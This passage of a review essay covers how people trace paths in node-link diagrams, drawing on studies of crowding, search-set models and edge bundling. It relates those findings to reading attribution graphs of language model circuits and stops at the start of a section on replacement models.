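At A, the reader takes the edge to B, which is much better aligned than the edge to E. The reader then goes from B to C, where the only way forward is through D to G. This first path, A–B–C–D–G, has four hops. A reader who stops here gives the wrong answer. A reader who goes back to A and tries E will find that F is better aligned with G than B is, and will reach G in three hops. Starting from G doesn't help, because the edge from G to D is better aligned with A than the edge from G to F.

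If B, C and D swapped places with E and F, the lower route would run near the line and the upper one far from it, and the same procedure would find the shortest path first. The graph would be the same and there would still be no crossings, so the two drawings would be equally good if judged only by their number of crossings.

The procedure can also lead people to follow the same edge twice. In Huang's illustration, a reader looking for a path from node 1 to node 2 tries 1–7–5–6, then 1–3–5–6, and then finds 1–3–4–2. The first two attempts both end with the edge from 5 to 6, which doesn't lead to node 2.

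Real readers are less strict than this. They don't measure angles, and they can't reliably tell which of two similar edges is better aligned. They may also follow a path that continues straight ahead instead of the edge that points at the target.

### When nearness on the page misleads

Choosing an edge by its direction makes sense because it is quick. A reader at a node can't tell how many hops remain on each route without tracing them all, but can see at once which edge leads towards the target. If the edges are all about the same length, an edge that covers more of the distance to the target will usually leave fewer hops. Force-directed layouts, which pull connected nodes together, often make edge lengths roughly equal.

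In the worked example, the upper route has four hops and is about 10 centimetres long, while the lower one has three hops and is about 15 centimetres long. A reader who stops after the upper route has found the shortest path in centimetres but not in hops. Huang's f1 could mislead readers in a similar way, because it had a four-hop route near the line and a three-hop route farther out.

On a map, the distance between two places often doesn't match the number of links between them. Two neighbouring districts may have no direct rail link to each other, while a distant city has a link to both. In *Where'd it go?* (Hale, McNeill and Bright, 2017), 201 people in Britain each saw one of three layouts and answered questions about popular rail commutes between 347 local authorities. When asked for the length of the shortest path between two authorities, people were right 74% of the time with a force-directed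 layout and 46% of the time when the authorities were in their true geographic positions.

Crowding is unlikely to be the main problem. True positions pack many authorities into small areas, but people still got only 48% right with the third layout, which spread those areas out while roughly preserving the geography. Hale and colleagues point to earlier research in which people looking at geographic layouts often considered the straight-line distance between two points instead of the number of hops. That tendency would send people along edges that bring them closer to the target on the map but no closer in the network. However, the experiment didn't record which edges people tried, and the layouts also differed in other ways, such as edge length.

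People did find a named authority more often in the geographic layout (68% of the time, compared with 52% in the force-directed layout), because they already knew roughly where to look. So a layout that helps people find the ends of a path may make the path itself harder to find.

Huang recommends drawing paths between important nodes close to the straight line between them and moving irrelevant branches away from that line. This works well for a diagram with one purpose, such as illustrating a known route. It is harder to apply when people will use the diagram to answer many different questions, because a branch that points away from one target may point at another. Software could move the branches once the reader has chosen two nodes, but the reader would then have to find everything else again.

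In attribution graphs, too, distance on the page is a poor guide to the number of hops. A direct edge from an early feature to the output lies on the straight line between them, so no other edge can be better aligned. If people reading the graph for the Dallas prompt have the same tendency, they will notice the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" before the route through "Texas". Unlike the readers of f1, they would have no shorter path to find. Nobody has tested this prediction on people who read attribution graphs.

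## Distractor edges and the set of paths people search

A distractor edge is any edge off the correct path that draws the reader's eye or that the reader mistakes for part of the path. Some distractor edges are sensible to try, such as one that points straight at the target but doesn't lead to it. Others mislead because readers cannot visually separate them from neighbouring edges. Dawson and colleagues recorded the wrong paths people tried, then wrote an algorithm to predict which paths people would try in a new drawing.

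### Crowding away from the centre of gaze

An object seen out of the corner of the eye may be easy to identify on its own but unrecognisable when other objects are close to it. Vision scientists call this crowding. It differs from poor acuity because the object is big enough to see, but its details get mixed up with those of its neighbours. People may also see a detail in the wrong place.

In 1970 Bouma found that people had trouble identifying a letter away from the centre of gaze if other letters were closer to it than about 0.4 to 0.5 times its distance from that centre. Bouma's rule usually sets this critical spacing at half the distance. If a label is 10 centimetres from where a reader is looking, other labels within about 5 centimetres of it can make it hard to read. Coates, Ludowici and Chung (2021) call the rule a rule of thumb in *The generality of the critical spacing for crowded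 optotypes*, and Strasburger (2020) argues in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision* that such a short statement of it is not quite right. Crowding also depends on what the objects look like. For example, letters with more strokes often crowd each other more.

The rule can be used to estimate roughly where crowding begins in a node-link diagram. Dawson and colleagues showed graphs of 75 nodes on a 12-inch tablet. If the nodes were spread evenly over a square 16 centimetres across, they would be just under 2 centimetres apart, so a reader could expect crowding at any node more than about 4 centimetres from the centre of gaze. Enlarging the drawing would not reduce crowding at a given node, because its distances from the gaze and from its neighbours would grow by the same factor.

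This estimate is inferred from experiments with letters, and nobody appears to have measured crowding in a node-link diagram. Bae, Cave and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science*, describe network drawings as understudied in research on how people perceive charts. They suggest that tracing a path may require moving attention carefully along each edge, which is plausible but not a test of crowding.

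*Contour integration in the parafovea and the near periphery* discusses an experiment in which people looked for a string of small aligned patches among randomly oriented ones. They detected straight strings equally well at the centre of gaze and up to 8 degrees away. Bent strings should be harder to detect away from the centre, because a stray patch is more likely than the string's own next patch to line up with one end of a bent piece. *Reduced Crowding and Poor Contour Detection in Schizophrenia* links people's difficulty seeing curved contours in the periphery to crowding, and describes background pieces wrongly joining with the contour. If the same happens with edges, a reader can look ahead along a straight path but not along one that turns sharply among other lines.

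### Evidence from mazes

The experiments closest to path tracing used mazes. Semizer, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving*, asked 24 people whether a route joined two corners of a small maze. The mazes were all the same size, so wider corridors meant thinner walls. People took about 20% longer with the widest corridors than with the narrowest. In a second experiment, wavy walls added about 10% to the time. People made errors on 1% to 3% of trials in both experiments.

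The routes stayed the same throughout, so the differences must come from how the maze looked. Crowding is a reasonable explanation for the effect of wavy walls, but Semizer and colleagues did not measure it. They favour a different explanation for the effect of width, that people more easily see a thin corridor as a shape against a background. Their width result is also hard to reconcile with one version of the tracing window that Jolicoeur and colleagues proposed. A window that expanded until it touched the walls would move faster along a wide corridor, but people were slower there.

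People seem to use peripheral vision to look ahead. *Peripheral vision and crowding in mental maze-solving* reports that people could judge whether a point lay on the path at distances much greater than the length of their average eye movement. Readers of a graph may likewise reject some edges without looking directly at them. But maze corridors do not cross, so mazes can't show how crowding affects a reader picking out the right line at a crossing.

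### Twelve people and 144 graphs

In the study by Dawson and colleagues, 12 students each searched the same 144 graphs over two sessions. Every graph had 75 nodes and 150 straight edges in a force-directed layout, and exactly one shortest path between its two coloured nodes. Participants knew that this path would have two, three or four hops. They held a pen over each node as they considered it, and the tablet recorded the sequence. A pilot with six other people also included five-hop paths, but people often gave up on them.

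Participants found the shortest path on 58.7% of trials, and longer paths were much harder:

| Hops in shortest path | Average success | Least successful participant | Most successful participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 35.4% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 6.3% | 68.8% |

Each length had the same number of graphs, so the mean of the three averages should equal the overall rate of 58.7%. It is 56.6%, which means at least one published figure is slightly off. The overall rate fits the later results of Yoghourdjian and colleagues for graphs of this density.

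Individual searches differed a great deal. On average, all 12 people considered only 6.1% of the nodes that at least one person considered in a graph. But people mostly kept to the same region. On average, 93% of the pen's visits to nodes fell inside the area that a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the two coloured nodes and all their direct neighbours. Dawson and colleagues do not report how much of the drawing this area covered, and the 93% is less impressive if it covered most of the drawing.

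One investigator reconstructed paths from the visits by going through the recordings for 24 of the graphs by hand and deciding which visits belonged to a single attempt. She covered up to the first 20 steps of each search, because later steps tended to be more chaotic. She could make sense of 95.8% of the steps. A second person might have divided some searches differently, and nobody checked this.

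### Where people started and where they stopped

Dawson and colleagues asked participants to search from the red node to the blue one, but people often worked backwards from blue, especially on hard graphs. On average, 86.9% of attempts started from one of these two nodes. After following a promising path for a hop or two, people were much more likely to drop it and begin again at the red or blue node, even if that meant retracing the same hops. They rarely explored outwards from the node they had reached, although Dawson and colleagues had expected them to.

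Restarting differs from a strict search by direction, which would go back to the most recent node with untried edges. It takes more movement, but it probably leaves people less to remember, because the coloured nodes are easy to find again, while a black node halfway along a path looks like every other black node.

People showed the geodesic-path tendency beyond the first hop. In 39.4% of attempts, they took the edge best aligned with the target at every node, and in another 26.2% they did so at every node except the first or last. They departed from it most often at the first hop, where they seemed to treat all edges in roughly the right direction as about equally good. They tried most of those edges before trying edges that led away.

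People also abandoned many paths before reaching the target, returning to a node already on the path, or using up the maximum of four hops. They often stopped after three hops or once the path had gone past the target. A correct path that overshoots the target and doubles back is therefore hard to find. People were more willing to continue if the next edge ran straight on or pointed directly at the target. Dawson and colleagues suspect that people were checking the next node out of the corner of their eye and saw no reason to go there.

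For a circuit reader, abandoning a path once it has passed the target may be safer than abandoning it after a certain number of hops. Edges in an attribution graph never run back to an earlier layer or an earlier token. If the drawing uses rows for layers and columns for tokens, a path that has passed the target's row or column can't return to it, so the reader is right to stop. Stopping after a certain number of hops is riskier because nobody tells the reader how long the path is. Both points are inferences from the structure of the graph and have not been tested on circuit readers.

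### Returning to paths that had already failed

Participants often retraced the same path, either immediately or after trying others, even when they had already followed it several times. Dawson and colleagues described this habit but did not count how often it happened, so we can't tell how much of the 90 seconds it took up.

They attribute it to the limits of working memory, since a person who forgets that a path failed has no reason to avoid it. One participant's comments suggest another cause. He tried to look for different paths but found it hard to look away from the one closest to the straight line. If so, people may return to a path even when they remember that it failed, because it still looks like the best one. A tool that marked the paths already tried would solve the memory problem but only partly solve this one.

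### Connections that only seem to exist

An apparent path is one that seems to exist because an edge passes over or under a node it is not attached to. For example, a line from X to Y that runs through the dot for Z looks just like two edges, X–Z and Z–Y.

Such overlaps gave people so much trouble in the pilot that Dawson and colleagues added a small white ring, or halo, around every node. An edge attached to the node crosses the ring and touches the dot, while an edge that only passes disappears under the ring and leaves a visible gap. Participants learned to read the halos before they began. They then mostly followed real connections, but apparent paths were still a common source of error, especially when the passing edge lay on top of one that did join the red or blue node. Some people said that noticing the gaps took extra effort.

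One recorded search shows how much time this can take. The participant first tried to go from red to blue through one other node, but that node was not connected to blue. After a short attempt from blue, the participant returned to the middle node and checked the area around it. The participant then tried to go from blue to red through three nodes, two of which were not connected to each other, and traced the same route from red to blue before giving it up and looking for another.

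Overlaps were frequent in these drawings. In the 120 graphs that Dawson and colleagues kept for their statistical test, the shortest path had three hops and 5.7 node overlaps on average. Liu's participants made the same kind of mistake in drawings without halos. Attribution graphs have many more edges than either study used, and their nodes are often text boxes, which cover more of the page than dots. Apparent paths are probably common there unless the software hides most edges or routes them around the boxes.

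### A straight run past the right branch

Real edges can also mislead people. In one graph, the correct path went from the red node to a black node, then turned toward the blue node. Three people reached the black node but followed an edge that continued in a straight line. Only one of them found the answer in the steps immediately after.

Dawson and colleagues suspect that people saw the straight run as a single hop and didn't notice that they could choose another edge at the node in the middle. If so, good continuation misled them. Huang and Eades had conjectured that people favor the target's direction over straightness. This case contradicts the conjecture, but Dawson and colleagues also saw searches in which people did favor direction, and could not say when people would favor one or the other.

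Three people on one graph are weak evidence of how often this happens. But the result does show a weakness in measuring continuity only along the correct path, which was hard to find here because a wrong path was straighter.

### The search-set model

The search set is the set of all paths that people are likely to try before they find the right one. Dawson and colleagues wrote an algorithm that predicts it for a group of people, given a drawing and its two end nodes. Dawson and colleagues set out the details in a supplement:

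1. At each end node, sort the edges by their angle from the straight line to the other end. The groups are "directly towards" (up to 50 degrees), "towards" (50 to 100), "away" (100 to 165) and "directly away" (165 to 180). Begin with the first group.
2. Follow each edge in the group. At every new node, take the edge best aligned with the target, or both edges if two are about equally good. After each hop, add the path so far to the search set.
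3. Stop following a path when it reaches the target, returns to a node already on it, goes past the target, or is one hop shorter than the shortest path. In the last two cases, allow one more hop if it runs nearly straight on or heads directly towards the target.
4. When the group is finished, check whether the set contains the shortest path as traced from both ends. If it does, stop. If not, move on to the next group.
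5. If every group runs out, go through them again and branch out from the second hop. If that fails too, treat the task as too hard for people to complete.

The algorithm looks for the answer from both ends because some people search one way and some the other.

In the infection graph, for example, A and G are 10 centimetres apart, as before. B, C and D lie just above the line between them, E and F lie well below it, and the shortest path is A–E–F–G.

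| Group | Paths added from A | Paths added from G |
|---|---|---|
| Directly towards | A–B, A–B–C, A–B–C–D | G–D, G–D–C, G–D–C–B |
| Towards | A–E, A–E–F, A–E–F–G | G–F, G–F–E, G–F–E–A |

From A, the edge to B is 18 degrees off the line to G, so it falls in the first group. The edge to E is 63 degrees off, so the algorithm leaves it for the second group. At B, the best-aligned edge leads to C. The path now has two hops, one fewer than the shortest path, and the algorithm would normally stop here. But the next edge points almost directly at G, so the algorithm allows one more hop, to D, and stops without reaching G. The search from G fails in the same way. In the second group, the path from A to E continues to F and then directly to G, and the path from G to F continues to E and A. The algorithm has now found the shortest path from both ends, so it stops.

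The search set contains 12 paths, which cover all seven people and use every edge except B–E. If B, C and D swapped places with E and F, the algorithm would find the shortest path in the first group. The set would then have six paths, none of them through B, C or D, so by this measure a reader would have half as much to search.

The example also shows a flaw in the algorithm, which uses the length of the shortest path to decide when to stop, even though participants did not know this length. A person who had reached D would surely go on to G and might give A–B–C–D–G as the answer. The search set excludes that path because the algorithm follows no path longer than the correct one. The algorithm also ignores apparent paths, so although it can predict where people will look, it leaves out two of the most likely wrong answers.

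### How well the predictions fit

On average, 87% of the pen's visits to nodes in a graph were to nodes in the predicted set, and people visited 86% of the nodes in that set. Dawson and colleagues consider this a good first attempt. They had tried dozens of angle limits on the 24 graphs whose searches they had analysed by hand, and small changes made little difference, so the fit does not depend on a lucky choice of numbers.

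The test was fairly lenient, however. A predicted node counted as correct if any of the 12 people visited it even once, and 12 people who search for up to 90 seconds each will visit many nodes. The rubber band contained an even larger share of the visits, 93%, but it may also have enclosed many nodes that nobody visited. The test also compared only nodes, so it didn't check whether people followed the predicted paths or tried them in the predicted order.

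If people search these paths, edge crossings on them should slow people down. Dawson and colleagues added up the crossings on every path in each predicted set. On the 24 graphs, this total correlated with people's average time (0.765) and number of errors (0.605). On the other 120 graphs, the correlations were 0.772 and 0.699. The number of crossings in the whole drawing had practically no correlation with time or errors (−0.046 and 0.006), although some drawings had twice as many crossings as others.

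This agrees with the 2002 finding that crossings far from the path hardly matter. Dawson and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments disagreed about the effect of crossings in the whole drawing because the search set covers most of a small graph.

The total also reflects how much searching there is, not just how tangled the edges are. A three-hop path enters the set three times, as paths of one, two and three hops, so its first edge is counted three times. The average total for a search set was 380 crossings, more than the 305 in the average whole drawing. A long search through uncluttered edges could score as high as a short search through tangled ones. Dawson and colleagues did not test the number of paths in the set separately, so some of the correlation may arise because searching more paths takes longer.

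### What the search set adds

A plain count of hops on the shortest path did about as well as the search set, with correlations of 0.816 with time and 0.661 with errors. The important question is thus whether the search set improves a prediction that already uses the shortest path. Dawson and colleagues tested this on the 120 graphs with a regression like the one from 2002, adding measurements in three steps:

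| Measurements in the regression | Variation in time explained | Variation in errors explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hops, turning and crossings on the shortest path | 75.2% | 54.5% |
| The same, plus node overlaps on the shortest path | 77.2% | 57.8% |
| The same, plus crossings in the search set | 79.0% | 61.4% |

Dawson and colleagues call the gain modest because the search set added only 1.8 percentage points for time and 3.7 for errors. By the usual convention, 2 points is a small effect and 13 a medium one. The search set did make the prediction simpler, because once the regression included it, crossings and node overlaps on the shortest path no longer made a significant contribution of their own.

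The results for errors go beyond the 2002 equation, which covered only the time for correct answers. The number of hops had the most weight in predicting time, followed by turning and then by crossings in the search set. For errors, only turning and crossings in the search set were significant, with nearly equal weights. Path length thus mainly affects how long people take, while turning and these crossings also affect whether they answer correctly.

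The regression can't estimate the effect of each distractor edge that branches off the path. Dawson and colleagues had to leave out the number of branches because it was so closely correlated with the number of hops in these graphs. They also left out node overlaps in the search set because these rose with the number of crossings. Some of the harm attributed to crossings may therefore come from apparent paths on the wrong routes.

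The same 12 people produced the data for building the model and for testing it. The 120 test graphs were new to the model, so the test is a fair check that it works on other drawings, but not that it works for other people. All the graphs also had the same size, density and type of layout, and Dawson and colleagues expect that other kinds of layout would need their own version of the model.

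## Edge bundling: a clearer overview and harder tracing

Dawson and colleagues' participants often made mistakes where edges lay close together or on top of each other. Edge bundling deliberately creates such places by bending edges with similar routes so that they run together for part of their length, like wires in a cable. This clears the space between the bundles and makes the main connections in a crowded drawing easier to see. Charles Joseph Minard used the same idea in 1864, when he drew a map of French wine exports as broad streams that split on the way to their destinations.

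*State of the Art in Edge and Trail Bundling Techniques* (Lhuillier, Hurter and Telea, 2017) describes bundling as trading clutter for overdraw. Fewer lines cross, but more lie on top of one another. This makes it easier to see which parts of a graph are strongly connected, but harder to follow a single edge to its end.

### Hierarchies and simulated forces

Modern bundling began in 2006 with Danny Holten's method for graphs whose nodes belong to a hierarchy, such as program files in nested folders. The method places a control point at the centre of each folder. It draws the edge between two files as a curve pulled towards the points on the path from the first file's folder up to a folder that contains both files, and down to the second file's folder. Edges between the same two folders follow nearly the same route, so they merge in the middle and fan out at the ends.

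Many graphs have no such hierarchy. In 2009 Holten and Jarke van Wijk bundled edges with simulated forces instead. Their program turns each edge into a chain of points joined by springs, with both ends fixed. Points on one edge attract the matching points on other edges, while the springs resist stretching. The program moves the points until these forces roughly balance. The attraction is strong only between edges that are close together, similar in length and pointing in similar directions.

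Both methods can merge edges that have no node in common.

### False connections on four nodes

*Edge-Path Bundling* (Wallinger, Nöllenburg and colleagues, 2021) shows why this matters with a four-node example. Nodes u and w are on the left, v and x are on the right, and the only edges are u–v and w–x. Drawn as straight lines, the two edges are easy to tell apart. If the software bundles them, they merge into one line and then split. A reader who starts at u can't tell at the split whether to continue to v or to x, so the drawing suggests two connections that don't exist, u–x and w–v.

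The merged picture fits seven graphs: the real one, the one with u–x and w–v instead, four graphs with three edges each, and one with all four edges. The reader can see which nodes join the bundle on each side but not which ones are connected. The problem grows quickly with the number of edges. If ten edges with 20 different end nodes share a bundle, any of the ten nodes on the left could be connected to any of the ten on the right, which makes 100 possible connections, 90 of them false.

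Slowing down and good continuation help people trace a single curve, but they are little use with bundled edges. A tight bundle leaves no gap between the lines, so slowing down doesn't help. Good continuation doesn't show which branch to follow at a fork, because both continue smoothly.

Bundling can also make an overview misleading. Wallinger, Nöllenburg and colleagues scattered 1,000 nodes at random and joined them in pairs, which gave 500 separate edges and no larger pattern. Three bundling programs, including the force-directed one, drew what looked like a network of major routes, and a reader would have had no way of knowing that the software had created them.

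Wallinger, Nöllenburg and colleagues use three measurements to compare bundled drawings. The first is ink, the number of pixels the edges cover after bundling divided by the number they covered before. The second is distortion, the average of each edge's new length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A straight 10-centimetre edge that becomes a 12-centimetre curve has a distortion of 1.2. The third is ambiguity, which reflects how many false neighbours a node seems to have because two edges touch or nearly touch at a small angle. In the four-node example, every node has one true neighbour and one false one. All three measurements describe the drawing, so only an experiment can show how often people mistake false neighbours for true ones.

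### Routing long edges along real paths

In edge-path bundling, the method that Wallinger, Nöllenburg and colleagues propose, an edge can join a bundle only if the graph contains another path between its two ends. The program works through the edges from longest to shortest:

1. Take the longest remaining edge, unless an earlier step has locked it, and set it aside.
2. Find the path between its two ends that makes the smallest detour, without using any edge that is already bundled.
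3. If there is no such path, or if it is more than k times as long as the edge, leave the edge straight and allow later paths to use it. The designer chooses k.
4. Otherwise, redraw the edge as a smooth curve guided by the nodes on the path, and lock the edges of that path so that they stay straight.

In a directed graph, the path must follow the arrows. Another setting raises each edge's length to a power before the program adds up the lengths along the path. A high power makes long edges add disproportionately to the total, so the program tends to choose paths made of several short edges.

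The edges u–v and w–x now stay apart, because no other path joins u to v or w to x. The same rule guarantees that the program finds no bundles among the 500 random edges, so its success on that test is expected.

In the infection example, suppose A and G, drawn 10 centimetres apart, have also met, so an edge joins them directly. The route through B, C and D runs just above that edge and is 10.4 centimetres long, so the program bends the direct edge onto this route for any k above 1.04. The edge from E to F is 6 centimetres long and its shortest detour is nearly 17 centimetres, so it stays straight unless k is at least 2.8.

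The drawing no longer appears to connect people who have no route between them. But a reader who sees a bundle running from A past B, C and D to G can't easily tell whether A and G have met or are only linked through the others. Wallinger, Nöllenburg and colleagues call this path endpoint ambiguity and say that all other bundling methods have it too. They also concede that two bundles, like two straight edges, may be hard to tell apart where they cross at a shallow angle.

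Path endpoint ambiguity could be especially harmful in an attribution graph. In the Dallas example, if the "Texas" supernode lay near the straight line from "Dallas" to the output, edge-path bundling would bend the shortcut onto the route through "Texas". The picture would then look much the same with or without the shortcut. Nobody has tested this on people reading circuit diagrams, but it follows from how the method works.

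### Merging edges only between complete groups

Confluent drawing uses a stricter rule, merging edges only if every node at one end of the bundle is connected to every node at the other end. In the four-node example, it would merge the edges only if u–v, u–x, w–v and w–x were all real, so every connection the drawing suggests would exist. People read such a drawing like a map of railway tracks, where a train can take any smooth route but can't make a sharp turn.

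Power graphs use the same groups, but the software puts an outline around nodes that have the same neighbours and draws one edge to the outline instead of one to each node. If three nodes all connect to the same four others, a single edge between two outlines replaces 12 edges.

Neither method loses any information, but both depend on the graph containing complete groups. *Towards Unambiguous Edge Bundling* (Bach, Henry Riche and colleagues, 2017) shows a directed network in which every node is connected to every other. The confluent drawing has two tidy bundles, one for each direction. With 5% of the edges removed, it has many overlapping bundles. Confluent drawing software also usually decides where the nodes go, which is a drawback if their positions mean something, as they do when the rows of an attribution graph represent a model's layers.

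### The 2017 comparison

Few experiments have tested bundling on readers. *An empirical study on the impact of edge bundling on user comprehension* (McGee and Dingliana, 2012) was an early one. Bach and colleagues later compared four ways of merging edges in a study of 15 people with no expertise in graph theory. The four were confluent drawings; power graphs; ordinary bundling, which groups edges by their position and direction; and metro-style bundling, which runs edges side by side with gaps between them, like the lines on an underground map.

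The graphs were directed and small, with 7, 10 or 15 nodes and 20, 30 or 50 edges. Participants had to find the shortest path between a node marked "start" and one marked "end". The path was one to four hops long, and in some trials there was no path. For each type of drawing, participants had to complete 12 practice trials successfully before doing 18 timed ones. The drawing disappeared when they signalled that they had the answer, so they couldn't check it afterwards.

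| Type of drawing | Correct answers | Average time for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Power graph | 86% | 9.3 seconds |
| Confluent drawing | 77% | 12.8 seconds |
| Metro-style bundling | about 84% | 13.5 seconds |
| Ordinary bundling | 77% | 17.2 seconds |

The accuracy for metro-style bundling is an estimate, based on the fact that 19% of all trials ended in a wrong answer.

People were significantly slower with ordinary bundling than with the other three. They didn't make more errors than with confluent drawing, which surprised Bach and colleagues, since confluent drawings contain no false connections. They suspect that people used the extra time to work out which edge went where. Bach and colleagues had made the task achievable by loosening the bundles enough to keep individual edges visible. The 77% therefore applies to mild bundling, and people would probably have done worse with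 tight bundles.

The experiment did not test whether bundling makes paths harder to trace than straight edges do, because Bach and colleagues left out straight edges to keep the sessions short. They cite an earlier experiment in which people found shortest paths faster with power graphs than with ordinary node-link diagrams. But they took their 2017 graphs from that experiment, and those graphs consisted of nested modules, which gave the power graphs plenty to group. Node positions also varied between types of drawing, so part of the difference in results may come from the layout rather than from how the edges were merged.

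### A direct link that six people missed

In one confluent drawing, a single edge led straight from start to end, but six participants overlooked it and reported a path of two hops. Bach and colleagues think the longer path was more visible. When they also accepted answers that recognised the two nodes were connected but gave the wrong path length, the error rate for confluent drawings fell from 23% to 8%. So in about two thirds of the errors, participants saw the connection but misjudged its length.

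Part of the reason may be that people were told to answer as fast as possible, which could have led them to stop at the first path they found. Huang's readers made a similar mistake with straight edges when a longer route lay closer to the target. Bundling also draws attention to some routes, because a thick, smooth bundle stands out more than a thin edge beside it.

Someone checking whether a change to one part of a program could affect another may not care if the path they find has one hop too many. A circuit reader would care in the Dallas example, where the extra hop is the step through "Texas".

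Many participants felt more confident with confluent drawings than with power graphs, although they were significantly more accurate with power graphs. They also rated power graphs the hardest to learn. Bach and colleagues conclude that confluent drawings can mislead, because people were highly confident in answers that were often wrong.

### Following connections that people distrust

The 2017 experiment recorded people's answers but not how they understood the drawings. In *How Do People Perceive Bundling?* (2025), Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues asked people to describe bundled and straight-line drawings of social networks whose nodes had positions in space. The participants had technical expertise but didn't know how bundling software works. The tasks were open-ended, and the researchers analysed what participants said and the marks they made on the drawings.

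People generally preferred the bundled drawings. In tightly bundled ones, they tended to follow false connections even though they said these drawings were more ambiguous. So people can notice that a drawing is unreliable without knowing which connections to doubt. A general warning that bundles may mislead would probably not prevent these mistakes.

Participants also saw more or fewer nodes as belonging to a cluster depending on where the bundles ran. They didn't know the data, so they described the drawings by comparing them to familiar things, and Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues warn that such comparisons may add meaning that the data don't have. The experiment was exploratory and qualitative, so it is good evidence that these misreadings happen but doesn't show how often.

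The effect on clusters may matter as much to circuit readers as the false connections, because these readers often have to decide which features belong to one supernode. If the shape of a bundle influences that decision, their explanation of the model could partly reflect how the software drew the graph. This is an inference from diagrams of social networks, where people had no labels or measurements to check their impressions against.

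### What researchers ask of a bundled drawing

Wallinger and Kobourov (2026), in *A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling*, collected 102 papers on bundling and looked for every task that the papers claimed, tested or implied that a bundled drawing supports. They found 444 such mentions in 49 of the papers and classified each by what the reader looks at and what the reader does with it. Nearly three quarters concerned node-link diagrams, and the rest concerned other drawings made of many lines, such as maps of flights. These are the counts for single lines and for bundles:

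| Task | Mentions for a single line | Mentions for a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether it exists | 6 | 15 |
| Find or trace it | 52 | 80 |
| Describe its properties | 0 | 36 |
| Estimate a quantity | 1 | 26 |
| Compare it with another | 0 | 20 |
| Judge whether the drawing shows it faithfully | 17 | 9 |

Another 136 mentions concerned the drawing as a whole, and 46 concerned comparisons between drawings. Wallinger and Kobourov conclude that bundling makes some tasks possible and others impractical. Readers can compare the thickness of two bundles only in a bundled drawing, but to compare two single edges they must separate them from their bundles, which undoes the bundling.

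The two zeros fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because they only reflect what researchers wrote about, and perhaps few researchers cared about the properties of single edges in the first place. Researchers haven't given up on single edges, since they mentioned finding or tracing a single line 52 times, but these mentions aren't evidence that readers can do it. Wallinger and Kobourov also used a language model to pick out candidate passages. A person checked every passage and corrected about 15% of the classifications, but this check couldn't recover tasks the model had missed.

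Only eight of the papers examined whether the bundles people see are real or artefacts of the software. This is a serious gap, because edge bundling can produce prominent bundles even from random noise.

### The case for bundling

The best argument for bundling is that it is meant for drawings in which nobody could trace an edge anyway. Lhuillier and colleagues say bundling becomes interesting with tens of thousands of lines or more, and that ordinary layout methods are good enough for smaller graphs. Bach and colleagues' largest graphs had 50 edges, so bundling had little clutter to remove. Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants did no better than chance on dense straight-line graphs far smaller than the ones Lhuillier and colleagues describe. Where people can only guess, bundling can hardly make tracing less accurate, and it may give them an overview.

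In a map of migration within the United States, for example, straight lines for the many moves between east and west cover the middle of the country. Edge-path bundling shows that this traffic divides into one stream towards the Great Lakes and another towards Texas. When the bundling accounts for direction, the flow from California to Texas divides further into three streams, which are hard to make out in the other drawings. Being unable to follow a single edge matters little to someone who wants to see where large numbers of people move.

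Some experimental evidence supports the benefit to overviews, but it comes from a different kind of chart. *Evaluation of a Bundling Technique for Parallel Coordinates* (Heinrich, Luo and colleagues, 2012) studied charts in which each line represents one record and crosses a row of parallel axes, one for each measurement. With bundled curves, people could still recognise correlations between the measurements and saw clusters at least as well as when colours marked them.

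Lhuillier and colleagues go further and say that bundles are easier to trace from end to end than single edges, because bundles cross less often. This is plausible, since each crossing on a path slows the reader. But a reader who traces a bundle learns only that some nodes in one group are connected to some in another. To find a path of several hops, the reader also has to know which nodes are connected, and the uncertainty grows with each hop. If each bundle on a three-hop path had two equally likely exits, a reader who guessed each time would reach the right node one time in eight.

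### Repairs

Several techniques are meant to keep the overview while making single edges readable again, and the simplest is to loosen the bundles. Bach and colleagues built software that lets people choose any stage between straight edges and full bundling, and they suggest that a looser drawing might have revealed the direct link that six people missed. The clutter returns as the bundles loosen, so the designer still has to choose between a clear overview and readable edges.

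Metro-style bundling leaves a gap between neighbouring edges in each bundle. In the 2017 experiment, participants were almost four seconds faster with it than with ordinary bundling. But a bundle of several hundred edges would need several hundred lanes, and Bach and colleagues note that complex networks can still look cluttered when drawn this way.

*Peacock Bundles* (Peltonen and Lin, 2016) uses colour to help people identify where individual edges start and end. As with highlighted paths, the benefit depends on each edge having its own colour, but a large bundle has more edges than there are distinguishable colours.

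Other tools leave the drawing unchanged and mark where it is ambiguous. *AmbiguityVis* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2015) does this with a heatmap laid over the graph. Readers can then see which connections to doubt, something participants in the 2025 experiment apparently couldn't work out for themselves. To find out which connections are real, they still need a way to pull an edge out of its bundle, such as a lens that bends nearby edges aside, or a display that highlights a node's neighbours when the reader points at it.

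Attribution graphs have enough edges to make bundling attractive, but bundling hides the sign and weight of individual edges, which a circuit reader needs. One edge may promote a feature while its neighbour suppresses it, and a reader can't tell which is which once they are merged. Bundling also hides the weights, so the reader can't judge which of two edges matters more. None of the papers in Wallinger and Kobourov's collection tested whether readers could make this comparison. Supernodes also merge edges, but they group features by meaning, whereas ordinary bundling groups edges by where they run in the drawing. Separating bundles by direction, which helped with the migration map, would help less here because every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one.

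## Attribution graphs: tracing a language model's computation since 2025

Researchers drew diagrams of language model circuits several years before attribution graphs. A circuit is the part of a model's network that produces a particular behaviour. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They attributed the answer, "Mary", mainly to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Attention heads are components that move information from one token to another.

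A diagram of seven groups is easy to follow but took a lot of work to produce. According to Ameisen and colleagues, early circuit research needed a specific hypothesis about each task and experiments to test it. Later software could find the important components automatically, but people still had to work out what each one did, which is hard because a whole component may have many unrelated functions. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced circuits through features instead. Ameisen and colleagues extended this approach in March 2025.

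### The replacement model

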